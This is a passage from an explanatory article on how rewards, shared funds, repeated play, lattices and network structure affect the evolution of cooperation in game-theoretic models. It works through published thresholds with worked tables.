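| 9 | 12 | 9 | 3 |

A player gains by cooperating when very few or nearly all of the others cooperate, but not in between. *Rewarding cooperation in social dilemmas* shows that the number of possible mixtures cannot exceed the number of times this gain changes sign, which here is two. In the donation game, her loss from cooperating is always 9c and only her share of the fund changes, so the gain changes sign at most once and cooperation cannot jump in this way.

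In small groups, ζ can also be below 1/n, and full defection and full cooperation are then both stable over some range of funds. With n = 3 and ζ = 0.3, a population of defectors remains all defectors until s exceeds 1.11. As s rises further, cooperation grows to 56% at about s = 1.24, then jumps to 100%. If the payer later cuts the fund below s = 1, cooperation falls to zero because there is no stable mixture at which it could settle.

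### When a group needs only some cooperators

In the prisoner's dilemma, every additional cooperator adds the same amount to what the others receive. Many joint projects instead need a minimum number of contributors. *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* (Chen, Gross and Dieckmann, 2013) studies groups in which each volunteer gives up c and every member loses a larger amount, a, if too few volunteer. A player may therefore have a self-interested reason to volunteer, because her contribution may decide whether the project succeeds.

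In one example, groups of 20 need ten volunteers, and volunteering costs 12% of the loss from failure. Without a reward, volunteering is stable at about 58% and at zero, and a population must start above 37% to reach the higher level. A fund larger than one volunteer's cost makes full defection unstable, as in the donation game, but only a few people volunteer if the fund is just above that size. This low stable level disappears once the fund reaches about 21% of what it would cost all 20 members to volunteer.

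A fund worth 22% of the total cost raises volunteering from zero to about 62%, but produces only 22% cooperation in the donation game. Chen and colleagues say the prisoner's dilemma needs much larger rewards because it lacks such a threshold. A payer who used the donation-game formula for this kind of project would therefore overestimate the fund needed for high participation.

### When players meet repeatedly

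Meeting the same partner several times also reduces the reward needed, because players can respond to what their partner did. Kangas (2023), in *The Effect of Punishment and Reward on Cooperation*, considers random pairs who play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Each match has a fixed probability of ending after each round. When a match ends, both players meet new partners whose past behaviour they do not know. Players either always defect or use tit-for-tat, which means they cooperate in the first round and then copy their partner's previous move. Nobody makes mistakes.

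Kangas's example uses T = 8, R = 6, P = 4 and S = 2, with a one-in-four chance that the match ends after each round, so it lasts four rounds on average. A tit-for-tat player who meets a defector earns 2 in the first round and 4 in each of the next three, or 14 in total. The other totals are calculated the same way.

| | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 24 | 14 |
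| Always defect | 20 | 16 |

The repeated game is a stag hunt even without a reward. If a share x of the population plays tit-for-tat, those players earn 14 + 10x on average and the defectors earn 16 + 4x. Tit-for-tat therefore spreads if x is above one third and dies out if x is below it. This threshold exists only if matches last more than two rounds on average. Otherwise, always defecting earns at least as much as tit-for-tat, even against tit-for-tat players.

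A fixed reward of φ per match for every tit-for-tat player lowers the takeoff share to (2 − φ)/6. With φ = 1 it is one sixth, and above φ = 2 tit-for-tat spreads from any starting share. Without repetition, the same payoffs would require a bonus of more than 2 in every round, or more than 8 over four rounds. Repetition reduces the reward needed because a defector can exploit a tit-for-tat player only once per match.

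The model has no stable mixture, so cooperation either dies out or becomes complete. If 25% of the population plays tit-for-tat at the start, cooperation dies out without a reward and becomes complete with a reward of 1. If more than one third plays tit-for-tat at the start, the reward has no effect on the final share. This conflicts with Kangas's interpretation of 100% minus the takeoff share as the percentage of people who cooperate, under which a takeoff share of 20% would mean 80% cooperation.

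Kangas also considers a targeted reward, which raises the payoff from mutual cooperation by a given percentage. A 25% increase adds 6 per match to the payoff of each player in a cooperating pair and lowers the takeoff share to one sixth, the same as a fixed reward of 1. At that share the two rewards cost the same, because only one in six tit-for-tat players meets another. Once everyone cooperates, the targeted reward costs six times as much as the fixed one. Like any reward given only for mutual cooperation, it cannot reduce the takeoff share to zero.

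A shared fund would be cheaper still in this game. Suppose the payer contributes F per member of a large population and divides the total among the tit-for-tat players, who make up a fraction x of it. Each receives F/x, and they earn more than the defectors when F is greater than x(2 − 6x), which is never more than one sixth. A fund slightly above 0.17 per person per match would therefore take tit-for-tat from a few players to the whole population, while a fixed reward would have to exceed 2 per player. A small fund is enough because the first few tit-for-tat players receive very large shares, and by the time those shares have shrunk, the players meet one another often enough to earn more than the defectors without them.

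## How large a shared fund must be on a square lattice

On a square lattice, each player has four neighbours regardless of population size, so the fund needed for full cooperation grows in proportion to the number of players, N. When everyone meets everyone, it grows roughly with N². For 10,000 players with c = 0.2, full cooperation takes a fund of almost 20 million if everyone meets everyone, but only 8,000 on a lattice, according to Jiménez and colleagues.

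Their threshold is 4c per head, or c per interaction, as in the other settings. They derive it by following a cluster that grows from a single cooperator, and it holds for nearly all of that growth. But a defector with cooperators on all four sides takes a larger fund to convert, so a fund just above the threshold can leave some defectors unconverted.

In the model, opposite edges of the lattice join up, so no player is at a border, and players copy the neighbour with the highest payoff. The fund ρ is a single total for the whole lattice, so a new cooperator anywhere reduces every other cooperator's share.

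### What the lattice does without a reward

Jiménez and colleagues built on the spatial model that Martin Nowak and Robert May published in 1992. May describes its rules in *Necessity and Chance*. Two cooperators get 1 each, a defector gets T from a cooperator, and every other payoff is zero. Each player plays the eight players around her and herself, and the highest scorer in the neighbourhood takes over her place.

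If everyone met everyone, this game would end with everyone defecting. On the lattice, both types survive over a wide range of T. When T is between 1.8 and 2, clusters of each type grow into areas held by the other. The pattern never settles, but the share of cooperators stays near 32% from almost any starting point. May reports that the main conclusions also hold with four neighbours and without self-play.

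Cooperators survive because those inside a cluster earn a lot from one another. In *Topological Traps in Evolutionary Games*, Segovia-Martin (2026) analyses a three-by-three block of cooperators surrounded by defectors, where each player has eight neighbours and does not play against itself. The cooperator in the centre earns 8, and those in the middle of a side earn 5. The best-placed defector earns T from each of three cooperators, or 3T in total. If T is below 5/3, the defectors next to the block copy its cooperators and the block grows. Above 5/3 the block stops growing, but it does not shrink until T reaches 8/3, because its outer members copy the player in the centre.

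Segovia-Martin also ran the game 1,000 times for each value of T on a 100 by 100 lattice, with half the players cooperating at the start. The final share of cooperators was about 94.5% when T was low, 43% at T = 1.6, 21% at T = 1.65 and 0.02% at about 5/3. It stayed below 100% even at the lowest values of T because thin lines of defectors survived between the clusters of cooperators. These defectors also affect the size of the reward.

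The 1992 model is a limited guide to how cooperation starts, because it needs many cooperators at the outset (a few scattered ones cannot form clusters) and because its cooperators lose nothing by meeting a defector. In the donation game, they lose c every time. The result also depends on players copying the neighbour with the highest payoff. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008) found in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* that most of the benefit of spatial structure in the prisoner's dilemma disappears under other update rules.

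*From Local Payoffs to Global Instabilities* (Aydogmus, 2026) maps the payoffs for which a small disturbance keeps changing the pattern on this lattice indefinitely when players have four neighbours and copy the best-paid one. With Nowak and May's payoffs, its boundaries give a range of T between 4/3 and 3/2. The donation game falls outside the range whatever its cost, so we can expect its patterns to settle.

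### From one cooperator to a diamond

A lone cooperator on a lattice of defectors collects the whole fund, so her neighbours copy her once ρ exceeds b + 4c. With b = 1 and c = 0.2, a fund of more than 1.8 is enough, whatever the population size. If 10,000 players all met one another, a lone cooperator would need a fund of more than 2,000 to earn more than the defectors.

After one round there are five cooperators in the shape of a small diamond. To see whether it keeps growing, compare the players on either side of its edge. A defector just beyond one of the four tips touches one cooperator and earns b. The cooperator at the tip also touches one cooperator, so she earns b − 4c + r, where r is the reward per head. Along the sloping sides, each defector touches two cooperators and earns 2b, and the best-paid cooperator next to her earns 2b − 4c + r. In both places the defector switches if

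r > 4c.

The benefit b cancels out because the two players being compared touch the same number of cooperators.

The cooperators at the edge do not switch to defecting if r is above 4c − 2b. Each has a neighbour further in who is surrounded by cooperators and earns 4b − 4c + r, which is then more than the 2b earned by the highest-earning defector nearby. The diamond therefore keeps its size when the reward per head falls just below 4c.

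Each round adds a layer of defectors who have switched, four in the first round, eight in the second and 4t in round t. After t rounds the number of cooperators is

2t² + 2t + 1,

which gives 1, 5, 13, 25 and so on. The step from 5 to 13 is a special case, because the defectors between two arms touch two cooperators who each touch only one. That step needs a reward above 4c + b per head, or a fund of more than 9 in the example, which is tiny for a population of 10,000.

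As the cluster grows, the reward per cooperator falls until it no longer exceeds 4c. With a fund of 800, b = 1 and c = 0.2, the cluster develops as follows.

| Round | Cooperators | Reward per head |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 800 |
| 1 | 5 | 160 |
| 5 | 61 | 13.1 |
| 10 | 221 | 3.62 |
| 20 | 841 | 0.951 |
| 21 | 925 | 0.865 |
| 22 | 1,013 | 0.790 |

The cost of a round is 0.8, so growth stops at 1,013 cooperators, about 10% of the population.

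### One layer more than the published formula

Jiménez and colleagues express the final size through the scaled reward, which on the lattice is

s = ρ/(4cN).

Full cooperation in the example corresponds to a fund of 4 × 0.2 × 10,000 = 8,000, so a fund of 800 gives s = 0.1. The paper's formula takes the largest diamond of cooperators with at most sN = 1,000 members, which has 925.

But a cluster of 925 still meets their condition for growth, because each member receives 0.865, which is more than 0.8. The 88 defectors around it therefore switch too. The formula applies the condition to the cluster after it has grown, but players respond to the rewards paid before it grows. The final cluster is therefore the smallest diamond with at least sN members, which is one layer larger than the formula gives.

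| Fund | Scaled reward | Cooperators by the published formula | Cooperators by the growth condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.01 | 85 | 113 |
| 800 | 0.1 | 925 | 1,013 |
| 1,600 | 0.2 | 1,985 | 2,113 |
| 3,200 | 0.4 | 3,961 | 4,141 |

The correction has little practical effect. In the example it changes the share from 9.3% to 10.1%, and on a lattice of a million players with the same s, a whole layer is less than 0.1% of the population. By either count, the final share is close to s, as it is in large groups where everyone meets everyone.

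The formula for the diamond's size holds until the diamond fills about half the lattice. On a 100 by 100 lattice, its opposite tips then meet across the joined edges, and the remaining defectors form another diamond. This second diamond loses one layer per round, again as long as the reward per head exceeds 4c. Since sN reaches N when the fund reaches 4cN, Jiménez and colleagues conclude that any larger fund produces full cooperation.

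### The defectors who are hardest to convert

We can test that conclusion by writing the condition for any defector, wherever she stands. Suppose j of her neighbours cooperate, so that she earns jb. Suppose also that her best-paid cooperating neighbour has m cooperating neighbours of her own and earns mb − 4c + r. The defector switches if

r > 4c + (j − m)b,

as long as she has no defecting neighbour who earns even more. The method is the same as Aydogmus's, who compares a cooperator and a defector at a contested border in the game without a reward.

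At the edges of a large diamond, j and m are equal and the condition reduces to r > 4c. Elsewhere j and m can differ, and the condition then also depends on the benefit b. The table gives the reward per head needed in several positions, with b = 1 in the last three columns.

| Position of the defector | j | m | Reward must exceed | c = 0.2 | c = 0.4 | c = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facing a long straight edge of cooperators | 1 | 3 | 4c − 2b | no reward needed | no reward needed | 0.8 |
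| At the bottom of a notch two players wide | 2 | 3 | 4c − b | no reward needed | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| On the sloping side of a diamond | 2 | 2 | 4c | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| One of two adjacent defectors among cooperators | 3 | 3 | 4c | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Next to a lone cooperator | 1 | 0 | 4c + b | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| Alone among cooperators | 4 | 3 | 4c + b | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.8 |

A defector surrounded by cooperators earns 4b. Each of her neighbours has only three cooperating neighbours, so each must receive a reward of more than 4c + b to earn more than she does. Two adjacent defectors are easier to convert because each has only three cooperating neighbours.

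This affects the last step of the growth from a single cooperator. On a 100 by 100 lattice, the diamond of defectors shrinks to one player, directly opposite the starting point. Suppose the fund is 8,001. Each of the 9,999 cooperators receives just over 0.8, which covers her cost. The defector earns 4 and each of her neighbours earns 3, so she does not switch. Her neighbours do not copy her either, because other cooperators next to them earn slightly more than 4. The population settles at 9,999 cooperators and one defector.

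To convert a single remaining defector, the reward per head must exceed 1.8, so the fund must be about 18,000 instead of 8,000. This larger threshold follows from the payoffs, but Jiménez and colleagues do not give it. Their simulations starting with one cooperator agree with their formula, but one defector among 10,000 players would barely change the average share of cooperators.

Whether one defector survives can depend on the lattice's side length. On a 101 by 101 lattice, the last defectors form a two-by-two block. Each defector touches two cooperators, each of which has three cooperating neighbours. All four defectors switch, so the published threshold of 4cN is enough for full cooperation.

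A reward above 4c + b per head also removes larger groups of defectors surrounded by cooperators, whatever their shape. Each defector in the top row of such a group has a cooperator directly above it with three cooperating neighbours, and that cooperator earns more than 4b. No defector can earn more than 4b, so the whole row switches to cooperation. The same happens on the other three sides, so the group shrinks every round until it disappears.

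The difference between the two thresholds is always bN, so it matters most when cooperating is cheap relative to the benefit. For 10,000 players and b = 1, the funds are:

| Cost per interaction | Fund of 4cN | Fund of (4c + b)N | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8,000 | 18,000 | 2.25 |
| 0.4 | 16,000 | 26,000 | 1.63 |
| 0.7 | 28,000 | 38,000 | 1.36 |

Most payers would not spend an extra 10,000 to convert one person in 10,000. The larger fund matters more if players sometimes defect by accident. With a reward between 4c and 4c + b, no one copies an isolated defector, but she does not return to cooperation either, so such defectors can accumulate.

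A fixed bonus does not leave this gap, because it must exceed 4c + b per cooperator from the beginning for a lone cooperator to spread, and a bonus that large also converts the last defector.

Even the larger fund cannot guarantee full cooperation from every starting arrangement. Suppose cooperators and defectors alternate like the squares of a chessboard, with b = 1, c = 0.2 and a fund of 20,000. Each of the 5,000 cooperators receives 4 from the fund, or 3.2 after subtracting her costs. Each defector has four cooperating neighbours and earns 4, so all the cooperators switch to defecting. Cooperation disappears completely only because they all switch at the same moment, and this arrangement is very unlikely to arise by chance.

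### Starting with scattered cooperators

Real populations are likely to contain more than one cooperator when payments begin. Jiménez and colleagues simulated this on a 100 by 100 lattice, placing 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 cooperators at random. They set b = 1 and used costs of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7. For each combination of cost, fund and starting number, they averaged results over 100 random placements. The share of cooperators usually became steady after about 100 rounds.

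Starting with several cooperators instead of one considerably raised the final share of cooperators, especially when costs were low. Ten cooperators, or 0.1% of the population, produced high levels of cooperation with small funds at all three costs. When 10% of the population cooperated at the start and the cost was 0.2, cooperation took hold without any reward, much as in Nowak and May's model.

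Based on the payoffs, several clusters probably do better than one because merging diamonds can leave notches between them, and some notches fill at a lower reward. A single diamond has only tips and sloping sides, where every new cooperator requires a reward above 4c. If a notch is two players wide at the bottom, each defector there touches two cooperators, one of whom has three cooperating neighbours. This lowers the threshold to 4c − b, and the same threshold applies to the next row once the bottom row has filled. A notch that narrows to a single player is harder to fill, because the defector at the bottom touches three cooperators and the threshold is again 4c.

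At a cost of 0.2, the wider notches fill without a reward. At 0.4, they fill as long as the reward per head is above 0.6, whereas a diamond stops growing once the reward falls to 1.6. The same fund can therefore keep filling notches until it is shared among about 2.7 times as many cooperators as when a diamond stops growing. At 0.7, the thresholds are 1.8 and 2.8, so the ratio is only about 1.6. This fits the simulations, in which the final share of cooperators fell as the cost rose but stayed well above the single-cooperator result even at 0.7.

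With a cost of 0.4 and s = 0.5, for example, the fund is 8,000. Starting from a single cooperator, cooperation would spread to about half the population. Jiménez and colleagues started with 100 cooperators and found that cooperation reached close to 100%, with most of the remaining defectors alone or in lines. Even if everyone cooperated, the fund would pay each player 0.8, half the cost of a round but more than the 0.6 needed to fill a notch.

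With the smaller scaled reward of s = 0.1, the same starting number produced irregular patches of merged diamonds. Cooperation was much more widespread at a cost of 0.2 than at 0.4, even though the fund was 800 at the lower cost and 1,600 at the higher. The scaled reward alone therefore does not predict the outcome once there are several clusters. The ratio of b to c also matters, because it determines how much easier merged clusters make the remaining conversions.

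More cooperators at the start also means a smaller first payment to each. An isolated cooperator needs more than b + 4c in the first round to keep cooperating, or 1.8 when the cost is 0.2, so a thousand of them need a fund of more than 1,800. If the fund is 800 and 1,000 people cooperate, each receives only 0.8. Isolated cooperators then switch to defecting, and cooperation has to grow from places where several cooperators happened to start together. The remaining cooperators each receive more because fewer people share the fund. At a cost of 0.7, the final share of cooperators hardly depended on how many scattered cooperators there were at the start.

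### Why a larger fund can produce less cooperation

In the low-cost simulations, raising the fund sometimes reduced the final share of cooperators. This happened with moderate starting numbers of cooperators and was clearest with large ones. Jiménez and colleagues attribute it to the shape of the merged clusters. A larger fund makes each cluster grow further before it stops, so more clusters overlap and their borders become ragged. Some defectors then touch three cooperators and earn enough for cooperators to copy them.

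With b = 1 and c = 0.2, such a defector earns 3. A cooperator next to her at the edge of a plain diamond would not copy her, because the cooperator also has a neighbour who is surrounded by cooperators and earns 3.2 + r. On a ragged border, the best-paid cooperator she can see may have only three cooperating neighbours and earn 2.2 + r. If the reward per head, r, is below 0.8, the defector earns more and the cooperator switches to defecting.

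Roca and colleagues found similar reversals on lattices without a reward. When players copy the best-paid neighbour, the outcome depends on which local arrangements earn more where they meet. A small change in payoffs can change which arrangement earns more and therefore spreads, so the share of cooperators can fall and then rise again as a payoff steadily increases.

Jiménez and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that a larger reward always means more cooperation. In their simulations, increasing the fund further restored the lost cooperation, because the cooperators on ragged borders then earned more than the defectors among them. In the example, cooperators overtake defectors at a reward of 0.8 per head. A fund above 4cN pays at least that much however many players share it, so the defector can no longer earn more than the cooperator in the comparison that caused the loss.

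## How the threshold changes with the network and the update rule

When players on a square lattice copy the best-paid neighbour, a lone cooperator spreads only if her reward is larger than her full cost. Under update rules that involve chance, cooperation can spread with a much smaller reward, or with none. The reduction depends on who competes with whom when a player changes strategy, and on the shape of the network. The thresholds below are for a fixed bonus μ per interaction in the donation game, and most assume weak selection.

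### A bonus works like a lower cost

A reward of μ per interaction lowers a cooperator's cost from c to c − μ. She earns b − (c − μ) against a cooperator and −(c − μ) against a defector, while a defector still earns b against a cooperator and 0 against another defector. The game with a reward is therefore a donation game with cost c − μ, so any threshold for cooperation in the game without a reward also gives the reward needed.

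Such results usually take the form of a critical ratio, (b/c)*. Selection favours cooperation if b/c is above this ratio, meaning that a lone cooperator takes over with a probability higher than 1/N. With the bonus, the condition becomes

b/(c − μ) > (b/c)*, so μ > c − b/(b/c)*.

If b/c is half the critical ratio, the bonus must be more than half the cost. No bonus is needed if b/c is above the critical ratio.

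Some networks have an infinite or negative critical ratio (b/c)*, but we can still find the threshold from the condition behind that ratio. Under weak selection, the condition is c < ab, where a depends only on the network and the update rule, and (b/c)* = 1/a. A bonus μ lowers the cost to c − μ, so the condition becomes μ > c − ab. If a is zero, increasing the benefit doesn't help, and the bonus must exceed c. If a is negative, a cooperator's gifts help her competitors more than they help other cooperators, so the bonus must exceed c by more than |a|b.

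| Critical ratio | Bonus must exceed, for b = 2 and c = 1 |
|---|---|
| Between 0 and 2 | No bonus needed |
| 4 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.8 |
| Infinite | 1 |
| −99 | 1.02 |

The last row is a population of 100 in which everyone meets everyone, where the threshold is c + b/(N − 1).

This shortcut does not work for a shared fund, because the reward per head changes with the number of cooperators. It also fails for a flat reward per round if payoffs are sums and some players have more neighbours than others.

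### Why b/c must exceed k under death-birth updating

Ohtsuki and colleagues found that death-birth updating favours cooperation when b/c is greater than k, on large networks where every player has k neighbours. Under this rule, the neighbours of a vacated place compete to fill it. Suppose a player on the lattice, where k = 4, vacates her place, and one of her neighbours is a cooperator and another a defector. She treated both alike, so any difference in what they received comes from their three other neighbours. On average, the cooperator has exactly one more cooperator among those three than the defector. The cooperator therefore receives b more than the defector but pays 4c, so her payoff is higher if b is greater than 4c.

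The extra cooperating neighbour results from copying. A player who has just copied a neighbour shares that neighbour's strategy, so players with the same strategy end up next to each other even if payoffs have no effect.

Wang and colleagues calculate the effect by pair approximation, a method that keeps track of pairs of neighbours and ignores larger patterns. It follows two quantities: the share of cooperators, x, and the probability that a cooperator's neighbour also cooperates. Under weak selection the second changes much faster than the first. Random copying is enough to rearrange who stands next to whom, but it does not push x up or down on average. The neighbour probability therefore settles before x has moved far, at

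x + (1 − x)/(k − 1).

The probability that a neighbour cooperates is then lower for a defector than for a cooperator by 1/(k − 1), whatever x is. Each competitor for the vacated place has k − 1 other neighbours, so a competing cooperator has, on average, one more cooperator among them than a competing defector does.

For example, if 10% of the players on a lattice cooperate, a cooperator's neighbour cooperates with probability 40% and a defector's neighbour with probability 6.7%. Among three neighbours, a cooperator therefore has 1.2 cooperators on average and a defector has 0.2. If half the population cooperates, these averages are 2 and 1.

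The last step is to put these probabilities into the equation for x. With the bonus included, the share of cooperators changes at the rate

β × (k − 2)/(k − 1) × [b − k(c − μ)] × x(1 − x).

The square bracket is the average payoff difference between the two competitors, and its sign does not depend on x. In a very large population, cooperation therefore spreads to everyone if μ is greater than c − b/k and dies out if μ is smaller. A fixed bonus produces no lasting mixture of cooperators and defectors, as in a population where everyone meets everyone.

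### The other update rules

Under birth-death updating, a reproducing player replaces one of her own neighbours, so a cooperator competes with the defector next to her. Her other neighbours include one more cooperator than the defector's do, which gives her an extra b. But the defector receives b from her and gives nothing back. These two benefits cancel, leaving only the cooperator's cost c, so the bonus must exceed c. Pairwise comparison has the same threshold because a player compares herself with someone she has just played.

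Under imitation updating, the strategies of a player's neighbours compete with one another to become her next strategy, as under death-birth updating, and they also compete with her current strategy. Clustering helps cooperators only in the first kind of contest. Adding up all the contests gives the condition b > (k + 2)(c − μ).

The table lists the thresholds Wang and colleagues derive for large regular networks, in which every player has the same number of neighbours. The last two columns use b = 2, c = 1 and k = 4, so cooperating for a round costs 4.

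| Update rule | Bonus must exceed | Per interaction | Per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | c − b/k | 0.5 | 2 |
| Imitation | c − b/(k + 2) | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| Birth-death | c | 1 | 4 |
| Pairwise comparison | c | 1 | 4 |

The update rule matters most when players have few neighbours. Under death-birth updating with the same b and c, the threshold rises from 0.5 with four neighbours to 0.8 with ten and 0.98 with a hundred. A larger benefit lowers the threshold. With four neighbours and b = 3, a bonus of just over 0.25 is enough.

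The threshold depends on which players compete on payoff, not on the order of birth and death that gives the rules their names. Clustering helps cooperation only when payoffs decide a contest among the neighbours of one player. These competitors are two steps apart, so the benefits a cooperator gives her immediate neighbours do not go directly to her rivals. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) also considers versions in which a low payoff makes a player more likely to be replaced. If a random player reproduces and her neighbours with the lowest payoffs are the most likely to be replaced, the threshold is the same as for death-birth updating. If players with low payoffs anywhere in the population are more likely to die, and a random neighbour then fills the gap, the threshold returns to about c.

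A payer who does not know how people change strategy cannot count on the lower thresholds. Wang and colleagues suggest using the success of an intervention as a clue to the update rule. For example, with b = 2, c = 1 and k = 4, a bonus of 0.8 should work under death-birth updating or imitation and fail under the other two rules.

### Cooperation can spread while defecting still pays

With b = 2 and c = 1, a bonus of 0.7 is above the threshold for both death-birth updating and imitation, but the game is still a prisoner's dilemma:

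| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1.7 | −0.3 |
| Defect | 2 | 0 |

A player gains 0.3 per interaction by defecting, or 1.2 per round with four neighbours. Full cooperation is therefore not a Nash equilibrium, but a large population still ends up there.

It can do so because players in the model don't work out what they would earn by switching. They only see what others earn, and the cooperators they see have, on average, more cooperating neighbours than the defectors they see. With this bonus, one extra gift of 2 outweighs the remaining cost of 1.2. Players are comparing others in different surroundings, whereas the payoff table compares one player's two choices in the same surroundings.

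The b/k reduction in the threshold therefore depends on people copying successful neighbours rather than calculating their own best reply. If they calculate, the bonus must be at least c on any network, so c is the safer figure until experiments show how people choose.

### Regular networks of finite size

Pair approximation assumes an infinite population and a network without triangles, in which no two neighbours of a player are neighbours of each other. Chen (2011), in *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs*, replaced it with a proof for finite networks. If each of N players has k neighbours, death-birth updating under weak selection favours cooperation when

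(b/k − c)(N − 2) + b(2/k − 2) > 0.

Collecting the terms in b gives b(N/k − 2) > c(N − 2), so the critical ratio is

(b/c)* = (N − 2)/(N/k − 2).

The threshold depends only on the number of players, N, and the number of neighbours each player has, k. A lattice and a random network with the same N and k therefore have the same threshold, with or without triangles. As N grows, the threshold ratio of reward to cost approaches k, which agrees with the simpler rule that the ratio must exceed k.

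For N = 100 and k = 4, the ratio is 98/23, or about 4.26. With b = 2 and c = 1, the bonus must exceed 0.53 instead of 0.5. The correction is much larger in small populations.

| Players, with four neighbours each | Critical ratio | Bonus must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −4 | 1.5 |
| 8 | Infinite | 1 |
| 10 | 16 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 6 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 4.26 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 4.02 | 0.50 |

A bonus below the cost c can work only if the population size N is greater than 2k, where k is the number of neighbours each player has. With k = 4, the network does not help cooperation in populations of eight or fewer players. At eight, each player has half the population as neighbours, and at five, everyone meets everyone.

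Chen's condition for imitation gives a critical ratio of 590/90, or 6.56, for 100 players with four neighbours each, so the bonus must exceed 0.69. For birth-death updating, Allen, Lippner and Nowak derive a condition that gives a threshold of c + b/(N − 1), or 1.02. The threshold is the same when everyone meets everyone, so a regular network does not change it under birth-death updating.

These results hold for any number of cooperators, provided they start in random places. In a small population, particular arrangements can do better or worse than random placement. *Fixation probabilities for any configuration of two strategies on regular graphs* (2016) gives an example with eight players who have four neighbours each. In this population, no benefit is large enough to make selection favour a lone cooperator, but it can favour cooperation from starting arrangements with several cooperators.

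The odds begin to favour cooperation at the threshold, but in a small population under weak selection they improve slowly beyond it, so a bonus above the threshold may still achieve very little. Chen's approximation for the fixation probability gives an example with 100 players, four neighbours each, b = 2, c = 1, a bonus of 0.75 and a selection intensity of 0.001. A lone cooperator then has a 1.04% chance of taking over, compared with 1% if the game made no difference. If half the players cooperate at the start, cooperation wins in about 51% of cases.

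### When some players have more neighbours than others

For irregular networks, Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, found an exact formula for the threshold under death-birth updating and weak selection. They derived it by tracing strategies back in time, since each player copied her strategy from a neighbour, who had copied it from another, and so on. If we trace two players' strategies back, the two trails wander over the network until they meet at a common source. The sooner they meet, the more likely the two players have the same strategy.

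Let t₁, t₂ and t₃ be the average meeting times for players who are one, two and three random steps apart. The critical ratio is then

(b/c)* = t₂/(t₃ − t₁).

The numerator reflects how often a cooperator pays the cost while her competitor, two steps away, does not. The denominator reflects how much more often her neighbours cooperate than her competitor's neighbours do. In a regular network of 100 players with four neighbours each, the three times are 99, 98 and 122, so the threshold is again 98/(122 − 99) = 98/23.

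This can fail on a star, in which one hub is linked to many otherwise unconnected players. A random walk on a star alternates between the hub and the outer players, so three steps lead to the same kind of place as one. As a result, t₁ and t₃ are equal and the ratio is infinite. Allen and colleagues calculated the ratios for stars with many outer players and found that small changes to the star make a large difference. The bonus is again for b = 2 and c = 1.

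| Network | Critical ratio | Bonus must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| One star | Infinite | 1 |
| One star with its outer players linked in pairs | 8 | 0.75 |
| Two stars joined through one outer player of each | 3 | 0.33 |
| Two stars joined at their hubs | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| Many stars with all their hubs linked | 1.5 | No bonus needed |

Adding one link between two hubs reduces the required bonus by four fifths. In some networks, introducing two people to each other could cost less than paying everyone.

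Most networks are less extreme. Allen and colleagues calculated the critical ratio for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 players, built in ten different ways. The ratio was positive for 71% of them, and on all of these it was larger than the average number of neighbours. Using that average as k in the formula c − b/k would therefore have given too small a bonus. On the other 29%, the bonus would have to be at least c. The average can also be too high. Players in the many linked stars have two neighbours on average, but the critical ratio is only 1.5.

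The critical ratio depends on more than how many neighbours each player has. Allen and colleagues found pairs of six-player networks with the same list of neighbour counts but different critical ratios.

Wang and colleagues report that their results also hold in simulations on random networks, small-world networks (mostly local links and a few long-distance ones) and scale-free networks (a few hubs with very many links). But they mainly compared costs, and every bonus in their main comparison was at least a third above the threshold. The simulations therefore support the general approach but don't show that the threshold stays at c − b/k.

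Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks*, offer an approximation that is easier to use than the exact formula. If all links are equally strong, their condition for death-birth updating reduces to

(b/c)* ≈ (N − 2η)/(N/k̄ − 2η),

where k̄ is the average number of neighbours and η measures how unequal the numbers are. To get η, square each player's number of neighbours, take the average, and divide it by k̄². A regular network has η = 1, which gives Chen's formula.

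For one of their scale-free networks, with 100 players, about four neighbours per player and η = 2.07, the approximation gives a critical ratio of about 4.6 and a bonus of 0.56. The bonus on a regular network is 0.53. In their simulations of networks with the same average number of neighbours, the critical ratio is lowest on regular networks, followed by small-world, random and scale-free networks. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations*, also find that the required ratio is highest on scale-free networks.

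### Close ties lower the threshold

People do not spend equal time with everyone they know. Allen and colleagues show that cooperation does best when ties are strong and mutual. The threshold depends on the chance that a partner picked by a player would pick her in return. When everyone has k equally important neighbours, this chance is 1/k, which again gives the rule b/c > k. If each person instead spends nearly all her time with one partner, the critical ratio approaches 1, and almost any cooperation whose benefit exceeds its cost can spread without a reward.

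For networks in which everyone spends the same total time interacting, Allen, Lippner and Nowak replace k with an effective number of neighbours. A player's effective number is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of time she spends with each neighbour. Someone who divides her time equally among four people has four effective neighbours, while someone who spends 70% of it with one friend and 10% with each of three others has 1/0.52, or about 1.9. If everyone in a large population divided their time in the second way instead of the first, the bonus needed with b = 2 and c = 1 would fall from 0.5 to zero.

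The effective number of neighbours for a whole network is a harmonic average, which depends mostly on the players with the fewest close contacts, so a few hubs raise it only slightly. In one example with 30 players, the average player has 5.6 neighbours, but the effective number is 2.47. The bonus must exceed 0.28, whereas the finite-network formula with k = 5.6 would give 0.76.

Wang, Yi and colleagues tested a related pattern, in which a tie becomes weaker the more neighbours the two people have. On a well-known network of friendships among 34 karate club members, this halves the critical ratio from 7.35 to 3.68, so the bonus falls from 0.73 to 0.46. These tie strengths also reverse the order of the networks, so that uneven networks need a lower ratio than regular ones. In the simulations, mutual cooperation forms most easily between two people with few contacts each, and stronger ties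 between them add to that advantage.

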